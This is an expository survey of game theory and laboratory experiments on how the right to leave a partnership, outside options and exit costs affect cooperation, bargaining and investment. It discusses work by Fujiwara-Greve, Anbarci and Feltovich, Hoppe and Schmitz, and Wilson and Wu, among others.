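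Leaving also hurts the wronged party less than defecting for ever does. If A punishes B by defecting for ever, both get 1 a round. Both would gain if A forgave B and they started again, and if B foresees this, B has little to fear. A gives up 2 a round by refusing to forgive when stuck with B, but only 1 a round when A can leave and get 2 a round, so A is still tempted to forgive, but less strongly.

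Economists have argued over how a right to leave affects cooperatives and other teams whose members share what they produce. According to *Voluntary versus Enforced Team Effort*, MacLeod reasoned that members of a cooperative can punish shirking because they keep working together. Justin Yifu Lin, writing about China's collective farms, argued that hard workers must be free to leave, because the threat that the team will collapse keeps the others from shirking. Putterman and Skillman (1992), in *The role of exit costs in the theory of cooperative teams*, modelled the choice of effort and used exit costs to reconcile the two arguments. MacLeod (1993), in *The Role of Exit Costs in the Theory of Cooperative Teams*, also pointed out that parting is more efficient than staying together when both partners would do better alone.

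The patience condition shows how a right to leave can either sustain or weaken cooperation. Suppose A could earn 2 a round alone and B could earn nothing. If exit is free and B shirks, A leaves and B drops to 0. If A shirks, it can leave and earn 2. An exit cost of more than 1 a round would keep A in the team after a breakdown, so whoever shirked would get 1. Compared with that, free exit leaves B worse off after shirking and A better off, so it gives B more reason to cooperate and A less.

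| | Discount factor A needs | Discount factor B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Free exit | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Exit too costly to use | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.45, they cooperate only when exit is free. If both have a discount factor of 0.6, they cooperate only when exit is costly. So an exit cost helps cooperation when the member most tempted to shirk also has a good outside option. It hurts cooperation when that member depends on the team and the others could manage without the team.

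A rule that penalized only the shirker would work better than either arrangement. A could still leave B, but would forfeit its equipment if it had shirked. But somebody would have to establish who had shirked, and partners often cannot tell. *Partnerships, Imperfect Monitoring and Outside Options* (Crosetto, Gaudeul and Riener, 2012) models a two-person partnership in which each partner sees only the uncertain result of their joint effort, not what the other put in.

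### When a cheat can start again with a stranger

A cheat that leaves can often find another partner, so its payoff after leaving depends on how people treat strangers. If everyone cooperates with strangers from the first round and knows nothing about their past, a cheat can get a payoff of 5 from one partner, leave, and get 5 from the next. Even a patient player gains by doing this, because it yields the highest possible payoff in every round.

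*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) models a large population whose members meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, either partner may end the match, and it also ends if one of them dies. Anyone without a partner then meets a stranger who knows nothing about their past. As a result, in any equilibrium some players must defect in the first round of a new partnership.

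One solution is for every partnership to begin with T rounds in which both partners defect but stay together. After that, they cooperate. If either departs from this pattern, the other leaves. Economists call the opening rounds trust-building, and the partners build trust by staying together through them.

To see how long the bad start must be, let s be the chance that both partners survive to the next round. In this model s takes the place of the discount factor. A new partnership pays 1 in each opening round and 3 afterwards, so starting again is worth an average of

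w = 1 + 2s^T

per round. The patience condition is the same as before, with this value of w. If s is 0.9, w may be at most 2.78. One opening round of defection gives 2.8, which is slightly too much, and two give 2.62.

With these payoffs, a slow start of one round is never enough to deter cheating, because a cheat gains 2 immediately and loses only 2 in the next round. Two rounds are enough if s is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. However many rounds there are, s must be above 0.5, the threshold for players who cannot leave. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara conclude that cooperation takes more patience when partners can separate. The slow start also lowers the average payoff, from 3 to 2.62 a round when s is 0.9.

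Average payoffs can be higher when only some players begin by defecting than when everyone does. In the paper's numerical example, the payoffs are 60 for cheating a cooperator, 55 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being cheated, and each player has a 95% chance of surviving a round. In one stable mixture, nearly nine players in ten cooperate at once and the rest begin with one defection. Players of the same kind stay together, while a mismatched pair separates after one round. A player who cheats and leaves may therefore meet someone who defects first, which reduces the expected payoff from finding a new partner. The average payoff is about 54, compared with about 50 when everyone begins with a defection.

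However, two new partners may want to skip the slow start. As long as everyone else starts slowly, neither can gain much by cheating and leaving, so this pair could safely cooperate at once. But if every pair did this, new partnerships would be so attractive that cheating and leaving would again be worthwhile.

Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, found a reason for each pair to start slowly anyway. They assumed that some players are myopic and always take the immediate gain, that nobody can recognise these players in advance, and that partners can choose how much to put at stake. For example, a full-sized first deal might earn a trader 10 if the partner is honest and lose 30 if the partner cheats. The trader could instead find out which kind the partner is through a deal a tenth of that size. If 40% of strangers are cheats, the trader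 loses 6 on average with the full-sized deal but only 0.6 with the small one. If 10% are cheats, the full-sized deal earns 6 on average and the small one only 0.6, so the trader would rather start with the full-sized deal.

A community may therefore need a fair number of habitual cheats to keep everyone else from cheating. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, show that if there are enough of them to sustain the slow start, letting each pair do what is best for itself does not make the community's best norm harder to sustain. Habitual cheats still do damage, and a community with a good public record of past conduct would not need them.

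Other obstacles to starting again can replace the slow start. A worker who loses a job may be unemployed before finding another, and new partners may have to exchange expensive gifts. These obstacles act as exit costs even though no contract mentions them. Ghosh and Ray also cite research on Kenyan rose exporters, who delivered less than they had promised when political violence disrupted supplies. The exporters cut deliveries less to buyers they had dealt with for longer, which fits the idea that a long-standing partnership is worth more than a new one.

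### Why cooperation may still be more common when players can leave

These results concern what a population can sustain once everyone has settled into a pattern, not how often a population reaches a cooperative pattern or how long it stays there. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *Repeated games with partner choice* by simulating populations of 100 players, in which successful strategies spread and random mutations produced new ones. Players could leave their partners in one set of simulations but not in the other.

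The researchers varied the benefit of cooperation from one to six times its cost, and the chance that a pair would continue from 1% to 95%. For every combination, cooperation was at least as common with the option to leave as without it, and on average it was 42% more common. They warn against reading much into the exact figure, because it depends on the highest benefit included.

The option to leave helps such populations escape universal defection. If everyone defects, a player who defects and then leaves does no worse than the rest, so this behaviour can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a newcomer can defect in the first round, stay, and cooperate with anyone else who stays. The newcomer loses nothing against players who leave and gains when it meets another player with its own strategy. This route to cooperation requires no minimum chance that the interaction will continue, unlike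 the comparable route when players cannot leave.

Leaving also groups cooperators together. Suppose half of the strangers a player meets are cooperators and half are defectors who never leave. Two cooperators stay together for ten rounds on average, and so do two defectors, but a cooperator leaves a defector after one round. A cooperator then spends ten rounds in eleven with another cooperator. With the payoffs from before, a cooperator averages 2.7 a round and a defector 1.4. But a defector who left after every round would avoid long pairings with other defectors and average 3. Against such players, cooperators need something like the slow start as well as the right to leave.

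In a 2024 working paper on the same model, Graser and colleagues compare leaving a defector with staying and defecting in return. Staying hurts defectors more when they are rare, because a defector whose partner leaves can exploit someone else. When defectors are more common, leaving usually hurts them more, because they mostly meet each other. The responding player, however, does better by staying only if the next partner is very likely to be a defector too, which happens in the model only when defection is already taking over. Wherever cooperation survives, players who leave do better than those who stay and defect in return.

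Graser and colleagues assume that finding a new partner takes no time and does not reduce a player's payoff. This helps cheats who move on, but it also helps cooperators escape them. The result that leaving promotes cooperation might therefore not hold if cheats found new partners faster than their victims did.

### Commitments that players can leave

Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, ask whether a right to leave makes promises to cooperate, made before partners begin, more useful. In the optional prisoner's dilemma, a player may cooperate, defect or exit. If either player exits, both get the same payoff, which is higher than the payoff from mutual defection but lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

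Without promises, populations in such games tend to cycle as defectors exploit cooperators, players who exit then do better than defectors, and cooperators return once defectors are rare. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* notes that this cycle usually continues endlessly instead of settling into a stable mixture.

Song and Han use payoffs of 2 for cheating a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being cheated, and vary the exit payoff between 0 and 1. Before playing, each player accepts or declines a commitment. It takes effect only if both accept, and maintaining it slightly reduces each player's payoff. Each of the 18 strategies specifies whether to accept, what to do if the commitment takes effect and what to do if it does not. The players meet only once, and strategies spread through a population of 100 by imitation.

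Free exit made players somewhat more willing to accept a commitment than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, unless the exit payoff was so high that playing was unattractive. But it did not make them cooperate afterwards. Cooperation fell almost to zero once the commitment reduced players' payoffs at all, and players exited more often as the exit payoff rose. There was no penalty for breaking the commitment, so defecting still had a higher payoff than cooperating, and leaving was safer than trusting a partner to keep a promise.

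Song and Han then add an institution that rewards players who keep their commitments. Under the strict rule, committed players get the reward only if they cooperate. The flexible rule rewards them for anything except defecting, so they can also collect it by exiting.

Suppose the reward is 0.5 and the exit payoff is 0.9, leaving aside the cost of the commitment. Under either rule, a committed player who cooperates gets 1.5 if its partner cooperates and −0.5 if its partner defects. Exiting guarantees 1.4 under the flexible rule, so a player should exit if it thinks its partner is more than 5% likely to defect. Exiting guarantees only 0.9 under the strict rule, which raises that threshold to 30%.

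The simulations match this arithmetic. Under the strict rule with an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward above about 0.75 was enough to turn a population of defectors into one that mostly cooperated. Raising the exit payoff under this rule reduced the number of players who committed and defected, while most cooperators stayed. Under the flexible rule, a higher exit payoff encouraged players to commit, collect the reward and leave, and fewer cooperated.

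However, more cooperation did not always make the population better off. The flexible rule produced higher total payoffs when exiting was very profitable, and over a much wider range of exit payoffs when the reward was 0.5 or less. These totals exclude the rewards, because the institution pays whatever the players receive. If exiting is worth 0.9, cooperation can add at most 0.1, so a strict rule that keeps players from exiting risks mutual defection, which is worth nothing, for that small gain. Raising the cost of the commitment from 0.1 to 0.2 favoured the strict rule, perhaps because players who commit and then leave have paid that cost for nothing.

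The players in this model meet only once, so they cannot leave to punish a cheat or find a better partner. The model therefore includes the temptation to leave but few of the benefits that Graser and colleagues found. It is most relevant to one-off joint projects, such as two firms preparing a single bid. For these projects, the lesson is to reward people for doing the work, not just for signing up, unless they have something nearly as good to do elsewhere.

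### What decides which effect is stronger

In repeated dealings, much depends on whether a cheat's reputation follows it. Suppose a cheat that leaves has a probability r of being exposed. If exposed, it finds no partner and gets nothing. Otherwise it joins a new partner who cooperates, and gets 3 a round. On average it can expect

w = 3(1 − r)

per round, which we can enter in the patience condition.

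| Chance that a cheat is exposed | What it expects per round after leaving | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 (impossible) |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Without a right to leave, the players need a discount factor of 0.5 to sustain cooperation. In this example, the right makes cooperation harder if less than two-thirds of cheats are exposed and easier if more are. A slow start with new partners would lower the first figures in the middle column, so the right to leave would harm cooperation less where few cheats are exposed.

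Information about a player's past need not be perfect to support cooperation. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* adds letters that players can give a partner once the two have begun to cooperate. New partners cannot verify a letter's contents, but its existence shortens the trust-building period, because a player who cheats and leaves at the first opportunity never gets one.

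Mistakes increase the losses from free exit. If each of two honest partners looks like a cheat in one round out of forty, and players leave at the first suspicion, the cooperative phase of their partnership lasts about twenty rounds on average. If each new partnership opens with two rounds of defection, a player loses 4 in payoff with every new start, or roughly 0.2 per round played. Players who waited for a second offence would lose less from mistakes, but they would let real cheats defect once without losing their partner.

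## Laboratory experiments on dividing a sum when people can opt out

In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix the sum that two people divide, tell both what each will get if they fail to agree, and change only that fallback. The experimenter can then see whether an option that nobody uses still affects the division, and whether people leave when they would earn more by staying.

### Leaving by choice or by force

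In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore and colleagues had people bargain by alternating offers, with a cost to delay, and found that the outside option principle predicted the outcomes well compared with split-the-difference.

The subjects did not act exactly like the players in Rubinstein's model, though. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) cites this experiment as an example of a common pattern, in which some people refuse an offer and then make a counter-offer that leaves them worse off. Such people either care about more than money or have misjudged the cost of delay.

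The deals could also have a simpler explanation. If people like equal splits but will not take less than their outside option, their deals would match the principle without anyone working out which threats are credible.

Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing what triggers the fallback while keeping its value the same. Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991), in *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, compared a game in which players could choose to leave with one in which breakdown was forced on them. If subjects cared only about equality and their own minimum, both games should produce the same deals. If they bargained strategically, a fallback worth less than half the sum should affect the division only when breakdown is forced. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, cite the 1989 and 1991 experiments as evidence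 that the outside option principle predicts well when people alternate offers.

In 1993, Kahn and Murnighan varied more features at once, including the discount factor, the risk of breakdown, the second player's outside option and whether a player could opt out alone. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reviews the results. Payoffs and opening demands changed 48% to 88% as much as the theory predicted, depending on the measure.

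### Opting out before hearing an offer

The outside option principle assumes that one player can still match the other's outside option before the other leaves. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995) studied a game without this chance to match. One player claims a share of the sum while the other simultaneously either claims a share or opts out for a fixed payment, which leaves the first player with nothing. If both make claims and these total less than the sum, each gets their claim plus half the remainder. If the claims total more than the sum, both get nothing.

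Theories that stress efficiency predict that nobody will opt out, because the two players can always share more by staying in. In the experiments, players who could opt out commonly stayed in when the payment for opting out was small but often left when it was larger.

The more a player can get by opting out, the less risk they should accept by staying. Suppose the sum is 100 and the player with the option would claim 50. Leaving aside any leftover, a player who can opt out for 10 should stay unless the chance of incompatible claims is above 80%. If opting out pays 45, the player should leave once that chance is above 10%. The other player could reduce the risk by claiming less, but the player with the option has to decide whether to leave before seeing that claim.

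Binmore and colleagues argue that trial and error is better at teaching people to win large shares than at teaching them to keep the other player from opting out. A claimant who asks for 60 and gets it sees the benefit at once. But if the other player opts out, the claimant gets nothing regardless of the size of the claim, and so cannot tell how much smaller it needed to be.

The first proposer's power also depends on who may leave. In theory, it is much greater in Sloof's "high-tech market" game, where a proposer can quit after a refusal, than in his "bazaar" game, where only the responder can quit. His experimental results matched this prediction once he allowed for a significant fraction of subjects who dislike unequal outcomes.

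### Half the predicted response

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) measured how strongly people respond to a fallback. They drew new fallbacks at random each round, from 5% to 45% of the sum, and told both players what they were.

Some subjects played the Nash demand game, in which both players name a share at the same time. If the demands total no more than the sum, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, each gets their fallback. Other subjects exchanged proposals freely until a deadline.

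Split-the-difference predicts that a player's share rises by 0.5 for each unit added to their own fallback and falls by 0.5 for each unit added to the other player's. The outside option principle predicts no effect from either change, because none of these fallbacks is worth more than half the sum. The subjects' behavior fell between the two predictions. Each effect was about 0.2 per unit in the demand game and 0.3 in free bargaining, or about 40% and 60% of what split-the-difference predicts.

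A fallback affected the division even when it went unused, but a negotiator who expected to gain 5 from a fallback worth 10 more would have gained only 2 or 3.

The weak response in the demand game is hard to reconcile with the theory of breakdowns. Players in that game get the fallback when their demands clash, not by choosing it, so it should count fully, like any breakdown payoff. Yet it counted for less than in free bargaining. Anbarci and Feltovich's explanation is that players in the demand game have to guess each other's demands, and half is the easiest demand to guess.

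Anbarci and Feltovich show that risk aversion cannot explain the shortfall, since the standard models of risk aversion still imply a combined response of at least 1. A simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff can explain the main results. The amount at stake made little difference. In an earlier version of the study, Anbarci and Feltovich (2011) report the same pattern for two sums, one four times as large as the other.

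### Earned fallbacks and options above half the sum

People may make little use of a fallback they got by luck. In their 2017 study, Anbarci and Feltovich therefore had 176 subjects earn their fallbacks before dividing £10. Subjects spent five minutes using a key to convert strings of letters into numbers, and each completed string added 15 pence to their fallback. The strings averaged about four letters for some subjects and about seven for others, but nobody told them how the difficulty varied.

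In 24% of pairs, one player earned a fallback of more than £5, so an equal split would have paid that player less than the fallback. The table shows the combined response to both fallbacks, where 1 is the full response that split-the-difference predicts.

| | Demand game | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half the sum | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One fallback above half the sum | 0.70 | 0.82 |

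People's tendency to divide equally explains much of this pattern. When neither fallback was above half the sum, 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% in free bargaining were equal splits. When one was above half, these shares fell to 5% and 8%. In that case, the combined response to fallbacks among pairs that reached agreement in free bargaining rose to 0.87, statistically indistinguishable from 1.

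That near-full response does not favour split-the-difference over the outside option principle, because both predict a combined response of 1 when one option is binding. Suppose A's option rises from 60 to 70 while B's stays at zero. Under split-the-difference, A's share rises by 5, and an equal rise in B's option would lower it by 5. Under the outside option principle, A's share rises by 10, and an equal rise in B's option would not change it. In both cases the sizes of the two effects add up to 10, or 1 per unit of change in the option.

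The results for options below half are more informative. At least in free bargaining, the response to these options was far above the zero that the principle predicts. However, the talks also had a two-minute limit, after which both players got their fallbacks, so a player who feared running out of time had a reason to treat the fallback partly as a breakdown payoff. Anbarci and Feltovich doubt that time pressure was the main concern for most bargainers, because most pairs that failed to agree had made no proposal in the last 30 seconds.

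Whether subjects earn their fallbacks or are assigned them may not matter much. The combined response was somewhat higher than in the 2013 study in free bargaining and lower in the demand game, but the studies also differed in other ways. Feltovich compared earned and assigned fallbacks directly in a separate experiment and found a small but statistically significant increase in the response when subjects had earned them.

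### Free bargaining in Paris and Tokyo

Navarro and Veszteg gave bargainers more freedom by letting them chat, make or withdraw proposals, and quit at any time. Their 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo played the owners of virtual chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, whose eggs earned the players real money. The twelve bargaining problems varied how many eggs each player's hens laid, how the eggs were taxed, and how many hens each player would get without an agreement.

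About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and the most common agreement gave both players equal earnings. However, deal-me-out's predictions were closest on average to the actual agreements, followed by those of a rule that gives both players equal monetary gains over their fallbacks.

Nash's formula performed poorly when the players' hens were not equally productive. In one problem, each player would get 30 hens without an agreement, but one player's hens laid twice as many eggs. Nash's formula gives each player 75 hens, because it does not depend on the units in which either player measures gains. The most common agreement instead gave 50 hens to the player with the more productive hens and 100 to the other, so that both earned the same.

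Deal-me-out succeeded partly because of this preference for equality. In seven of the twelve problems, equal earnings left neither player below its outside option, so deal-me-out and equal division predicted the same agreement, and only the other five problems can distinguish them. In one of those five, all hens were equally productive and the players' outside options were 90 and 30 hens. Equal division would give them 75 each, deal-me-out 90 and 60, and split-the-difference 105 and 45. In 79% of agreements, both players got at least their outside options.

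In another problem, one player had an outside option of 180 but would get only 100 from an equal division. More than half of the agreements gave a player less than they could have earned by clicking a button to quit, which neither bargaining theory allows. Accepting an equal division meant giving up only 80 units, worth 80 euro cents in Paris and 80 yen in Tokyo. Equal divisions became rare when they would have cost the stronger player 62% or more of their outside option.

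Weaker players often secured these agreements by holding out. In just over half of the cases where someone accepted less than their outside option, the weaker player had opened with an equal split and refused to take less. Holding out could also prevent a deal. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker player had refused to earn less than their partner, even though the partner had offered more than the weaker player's outside option.

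When an equal split gave both players at least their outside options, an extra hen in a player's option raised that player's share by at most a tenth of a hen. When an equal split would have given one player less than its outside option, the effect rose to about 0.3 of a hen. Players responded much less to small options than subjects did in Anbarci and Feltovich's free bargaining, perhaps partly because those subjects could not chat.

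### Robots that demand 70% of the sum

An outside option may also discourage people from posing as bargainers who never give in, as Compte and Jehiel's model implies. Heggedal and colleagues tested this with students in Oslo and Copenhagen, who made alternating offers over a sum that shrank by 10% each round. The four treatments varied whether subjects could face a robot and whether they could opt out. In the treatments with robots, each subject had a one in four chance of facing one, which always demanded 70% and never accepted less. In the treatments with an outside option, either player could opt out on their turn, and each then got a third of the remaining sum.

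A robot leaves its opponent only 30% of the sum, less than the third the opponent would get by opting out, so the option should remove the incentive to imitate a robot.

People imitated the robots less when they could opt out. Without that option, 45% of people's opening demands when robots were present were for exactly 70% of the sum, compared with 13% with it. The option also reduced the average delay in matches between two people from 1.6 rounds to 0.3.

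When there were no robots, 11% of people opened with demands above two thirds without the option to opt out, and 10% did with it. Heggedal and colleagues take this as a sign that between 10% and 13% of people are obstinate of their own accord, and that about a third of subjects imitated the robots when nobody could opt out. They suggest that imitation requires a shared idea of what an obstinate player would demand, which the robots supplied. In an extra treatment, subjects learned after each game whether they had faced a robot, and this changed the share of 70% demands by less than one percentage point. Subjects therefore do not seem to have imitated robots mainly to keep their opponents from learning that a person had made the demand.

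Pairs who could opt out agreed faster, but this did not save money overall. With robots present in the session, pairs of people who could opt out lost 11% of the sum on average. The loss for pairs who could not opt out differed by only two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In games with the option that ended in agreement, the loss was 2%. The losses from opting out therefore offset the gain from less imitation and delay.

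If a player opted out immediately, each player got a third of the sum and the remaining third disappeared, which is about as much as they would have lost by agreeing after four rounds of delay. Responders opted out immediately in 18% of matches between people in the sessions with robots and in 16% of matches in the sessions without them.

Some of these exits made financial sense, because the proposer had demanded more than two thirds. But many people left when they could have earned more by accepting. The average demand that led to an immediate exit was 65% with robots and 61% without them, which would have left the responder 35% or 39%.

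A dislike of being behind can explain this. Suppose a responder counts every point by which the proposer is ahead as half a point lost. A demand of 60 leaves the responder with 40, which is 20 less than the proposer gets, so the 40 is worth only 30 to the responder. Opting out gives each player 33, which the responder prefers. This responder would opt out if the proposer demanded more than about 58. Opting out also punishes the proposer, which some people may value in itself.

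The option paid both players the same amount, so leaving was an unusually attractive way to restore equality. If it had paid the responder 33 and the proposer 60, the same responder would have had less reason to leave. With equal options, split-the-difference and the outside option principle also both predict a nearly even division, so the experiment does not help to choose between them.

### Fairness, the pull of equal division and learning

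Fairness explains why people reject profitable but unequal offers, but a dislike of inequality does not fully explain why exact halves are so common. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Güth and co-authors in which a proposer had to choose between demanding 85% of a sum and demanding one other share. Proposers chose 85% much less often when the alternative was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. Someone who only wanted to reduce inequality would find all three alternatives similarly appealing. An equal split seems to have extra appeal, perhaps because both sides immediately recognise it as a natural place to settle.

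The two explanations predict different behavior when an equal split costs someone money. If people choose half mainly because it is the obvious answer, they should abandon it once one side would do better by leaving, as most of Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects did. If they value equality for its own sake, some should accept a loss to get it, as many people in Paris and Tokyo did.

Personal contact may strengthen the wish for equality. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, one player could get about 80% of the sum without an agreement, yet many pairs divided it equally. They bargained face to face and had to sign a record of their deal together. In 1985, Hoffman and Spitzer let some subjects win the better position in a game of skill and told some that using it was acceptable. The instructions had more effect than the game. Even when both were used, the stronger player earned less on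 average than they would have by refusing a deal.

Subjects show little sign of moving closer to the theory with practice over the length of an experiment, as they should if they simply failed to understand their position. Anbarci and Feltovich found the weak response to fallbacks in both early and late rounds of their 2013 study. In their 2017 study, the response was stronger in the last bargaining round than in the first, but the evidence for that change was weak. Heggedal and colleagues found that demands above two thirds became less common over the first three games and then levelled off, even though other players routinely refused them.

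Ten games is not much practice, and people who bargain for a living may learn more. But experience won't necessarily make them more cooperative. If *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, by Binmore and colleagues, is right, experience may teach them to demand more and teach the people they bargain with to leave.

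## Laboratory experiments on investment and on leaving a partner

In the experiments on dividing a sum, the money was there from the start, but a joint project usually requires somebody to spend money first, and the risk of hold-up may discourage them. Several experimenters have therefore added an investment stage before the bargaining to see whether fallbacks also affect how much people invest.

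### Investing when one side has an outside option

Under the outside option principle, hold-up disappears when the party that does not invest has a binding outside option, because the investor then keeps everything its investment adds. Suppose a project yields 100, or 120 if A first spends 15. With an equal split, investing raises A's share by only 10, which is less than the cost. If B has an outside option worth 70, B receives 70 whether or not A invests, so investing raises A's share from 30 to 50, which more than covers the cost.

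Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek tested how outside options affect specific investments in *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004). Investment still fell short of the efficient level when the outside option was binding, but hold-up was less of a problem than the theory predicts when it was not.

Ideas of fairness could explain both results. The cure works only if B takes exactly 70 and leaves A everything the investment adds. If B insisted on 70 plus half the remainder, A's share would rise by only 10, and A would again lose by investing. Without a binding option, fairness may help A, because B may feel it should share the cost of the investment. If they first reimbursed A's 15 and then split the other 105 equally, A would be 2.5 better off by investing.

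Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001), in *On the relation between asset ownership and specific investments*, gave the fallback to the investor instead. Suppose A has a fallback of 70, which the investment does not change. If the fallback is a disagreement payoff, A gets 85 without the investment and 95 with it, so A gains the same 10 as before. If it is an outside option, A gets 70 either way and has no reason to invest. Theory therefore predicts that a better fallback leaves investment unchanged in the first case and may reduce it in the second. The subjects' investments differed in this way, although they invested more on average than predicted. So how people would come to receive a fallback seems to affect their decisions even before the bargaining begins.

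### Contracts that the buyer can escape

A contract can also protect an investor, unless the other side can ignore it and bargain again. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) studied this with 960 participants in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* A seller could spend 8 euros to adapt an item for a buyer, raising its value to the buyer from 10 to 22 euros. The buyer could see whether the seller had adapted the item, but the contract could not make the price depend on it. Each pair played once.

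Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) later had AI agents play a game with the same structure. Their paper, *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, lists the human results for four of the treatments. The percentages cover all pairs, including those in which someone refused to take part or sign.

| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | Theory's prediction | Pairs that invested |
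|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | No investment | 41.5% (22 of 53) |
| Fixed price | The buyer has to pay 15 | No investment | 23.4% (15 of 64) |
| Firm option | The buyer may buy at 15, or there is no sale | Investment | 90.9% (50 of 55) |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at 15 or name another price | No investment | 67.2% (43 of 64) |

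With a fixed price, the seller gets 15 whether or not it invests, so it has no reason to spend 8 on investing. The buyer should foresee paying 15 for an item worth 10 and refuse to sign. With a firm option, the buyer will pay 15 only for the adapted item, so the seller earns 7 by investing and nothing otherwise. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and name a new price, it can offer almost nothing once the seller has invested. In theory, the renegotiable option should therefore be as useless as having no contract, but it raised investment by 26 percentage points.

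Ordinary generosity does not easily explain the increase. According to Yao and colleagues, Hoppe and Schmitz argue that standard models of social preferences, in which people care about each other's payoffs, predict the same investment with a renegotiable option as with no contract. In both cases the buyer can set the price after the seller has invested.

Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract works as a reference point, an idea that Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008. A seller who has signed an option at 15 feels entitled to about 15. If the buyer then offers 9, the seller may refuse out of resentment, even though refusing turns a profit of 1 into a loss of 8. A buyer who expects this would rather pay 15 and keep a sure profit of 7.

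However, the contract price of 15 was also the fairest price, since it left the seller and the buyer with 7 each. If they split the item's value equally, the price would be 5 without the investment and 11 with it, and the extra 6 would not cover the seller's cost. The contract may simply have drawn attention to a price that takes this cost into account. A contract price of 18 would help separate the explanations, since a seller who felt entitled to the contract price would then resent an offer of 15.

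Signing may also work as a promise, so a buyer who signs an option at 15 may feel bound to use it, regardless of what the seller feels entitled to. Yao and colleagues cite experiments by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson in which promises and threats both reduced hold-up, and fairness made promises more credible than threats. Hoppe and Schmitz say only that their result might be due to reference points.

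The renegotiable option protected investment less well than the firm one. About a third of pairs did not invest when the buyer could return to bargaining, compared with one in eleven when the buyer could not.

### Ending a repeated partnership

When partners work together repeatedly, a good outside option should make cooperation harder to sustain, because a partner who cheats can then leave and take it. Wilson and Wu tested this in *At-Will Relationships* (2016) with 291 people at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, two partners chose between high and low effort. They saw whether their project succeeded but not what the other had chosen. The project had a 98% chance of success if both worked hard, 50% if only one did and 10% if neither did. On average, each partner earned $1.47 a round if both worked hard and $1.15 if both shirked. If only one shirked, the shirker earned $1.75 and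 the other earned $0.75. After each round, the payments had a four in five chance of continuing.

In some sessions the partners had to stay together. In others, either partner could end the partnership permanently, and both then received a fixed payment in each remaining round. In the table, a pair that has split up counts as not cooperating.

| Payment per round after a break-up | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 5 | Share of rounds 2–5 spent together |
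|---|---|---|---|
| No right to leave | 49% | 36% | 100% |
| $0.75 | 63% | 51% | 97% |
| $0.85 | 63% | 49% | 98% |
| $0.95 | 83% | 63% | 94% |
| $1.05 | 63% | 37% | 75% |
| $1.15 | 51% | 37% | 79% |
| $1.25 | 60% | 37% | 76% |
| $1.35 | 53% | 31% | 74% |

Wilson and Wu ran three sessions with no right to leave, three with a payment of $0.75 and three with a payment of $1.25, but only one for each of the other payments, so small differences between rows mean little.

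People cooperated more at first when they could leave, even when leaving paid only $0.75. Theory does not explain this, because a dissatisfied partner could earn $1.15 by staying and shirking. Hardly anyone left. Wilson and Wu suggest that having the option may prompt people to think ahead.

A better outside option had no significant effect on cooperation among pairs that were still together, but it made pairs split up more often. Subjects who had worked hard on a project that failed left 4% of the time if leaving paid less than $1 and 27% of the time if it paid more. They started to leave often at $1.05, although staying and shirking would have earned them more on average. Shirking usually pays exactly $1 in a round and never less, so a cautious person might prefer a certain $1.05.

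These break-ups reduced earnings. Wilson and Wu measure efficiency on a scale where a pair that always shirks scores 0% and a pair that always works scores 100%. Once subjects had some experience, efficiency averaged about 47% when leaving paid less than $1. It fell to about 24% at $1.05, then rose by about 10 percentage points for each additional 10 cents, mainly because separated partners received more. Efficiency was significantly higher than in sessions where nobody could leave at four of the seven payments, and significantly lower only at $1.05.

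At $1.35, self-interested players should not cooperate at all. The project still succeeds half the time when a player secretly shirks, and a break-up pays almost as much as cooperating, so the threat of a break-up is too weak to deter shirking. Both players would do best to leave at once, which gives a score of 62.5%. More than half of the subjects began by cooperating anyway, and the average score was only 54.6%.

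### Who bears the cost of a break-up

Wilson and Wu then gave the two partners different payments after a break-up. The table compares their three rules for doing this with equal payments, using figures from the last ten games of each session.

| Who gets more after a break-up | Payments per round | Cooperated in round 1 | Share of rounds 2–5 spent together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither partner | $1.25 each | 57% | 70% |
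| The partner who leaves | $1.25 and $0.75 | 9% | 1% |
| The partner who did not leave | $1.35 and $1.25 | 48% | 76% |
| The partner who cooperated more | $1.25 and $0.75 | 89% | 94% |

When the leaver got more, 89% of subjects left at the first opportunity, and efficiency was −46%. If both left in the same round, each could expect only $1.00 a round, less than they would have earned by both shirking. But anyone who expected their partner to leave had to leave too or risk getting $0.75. Wilson and Wu compare this to partners who desert a failing law firm and take their clients with them.

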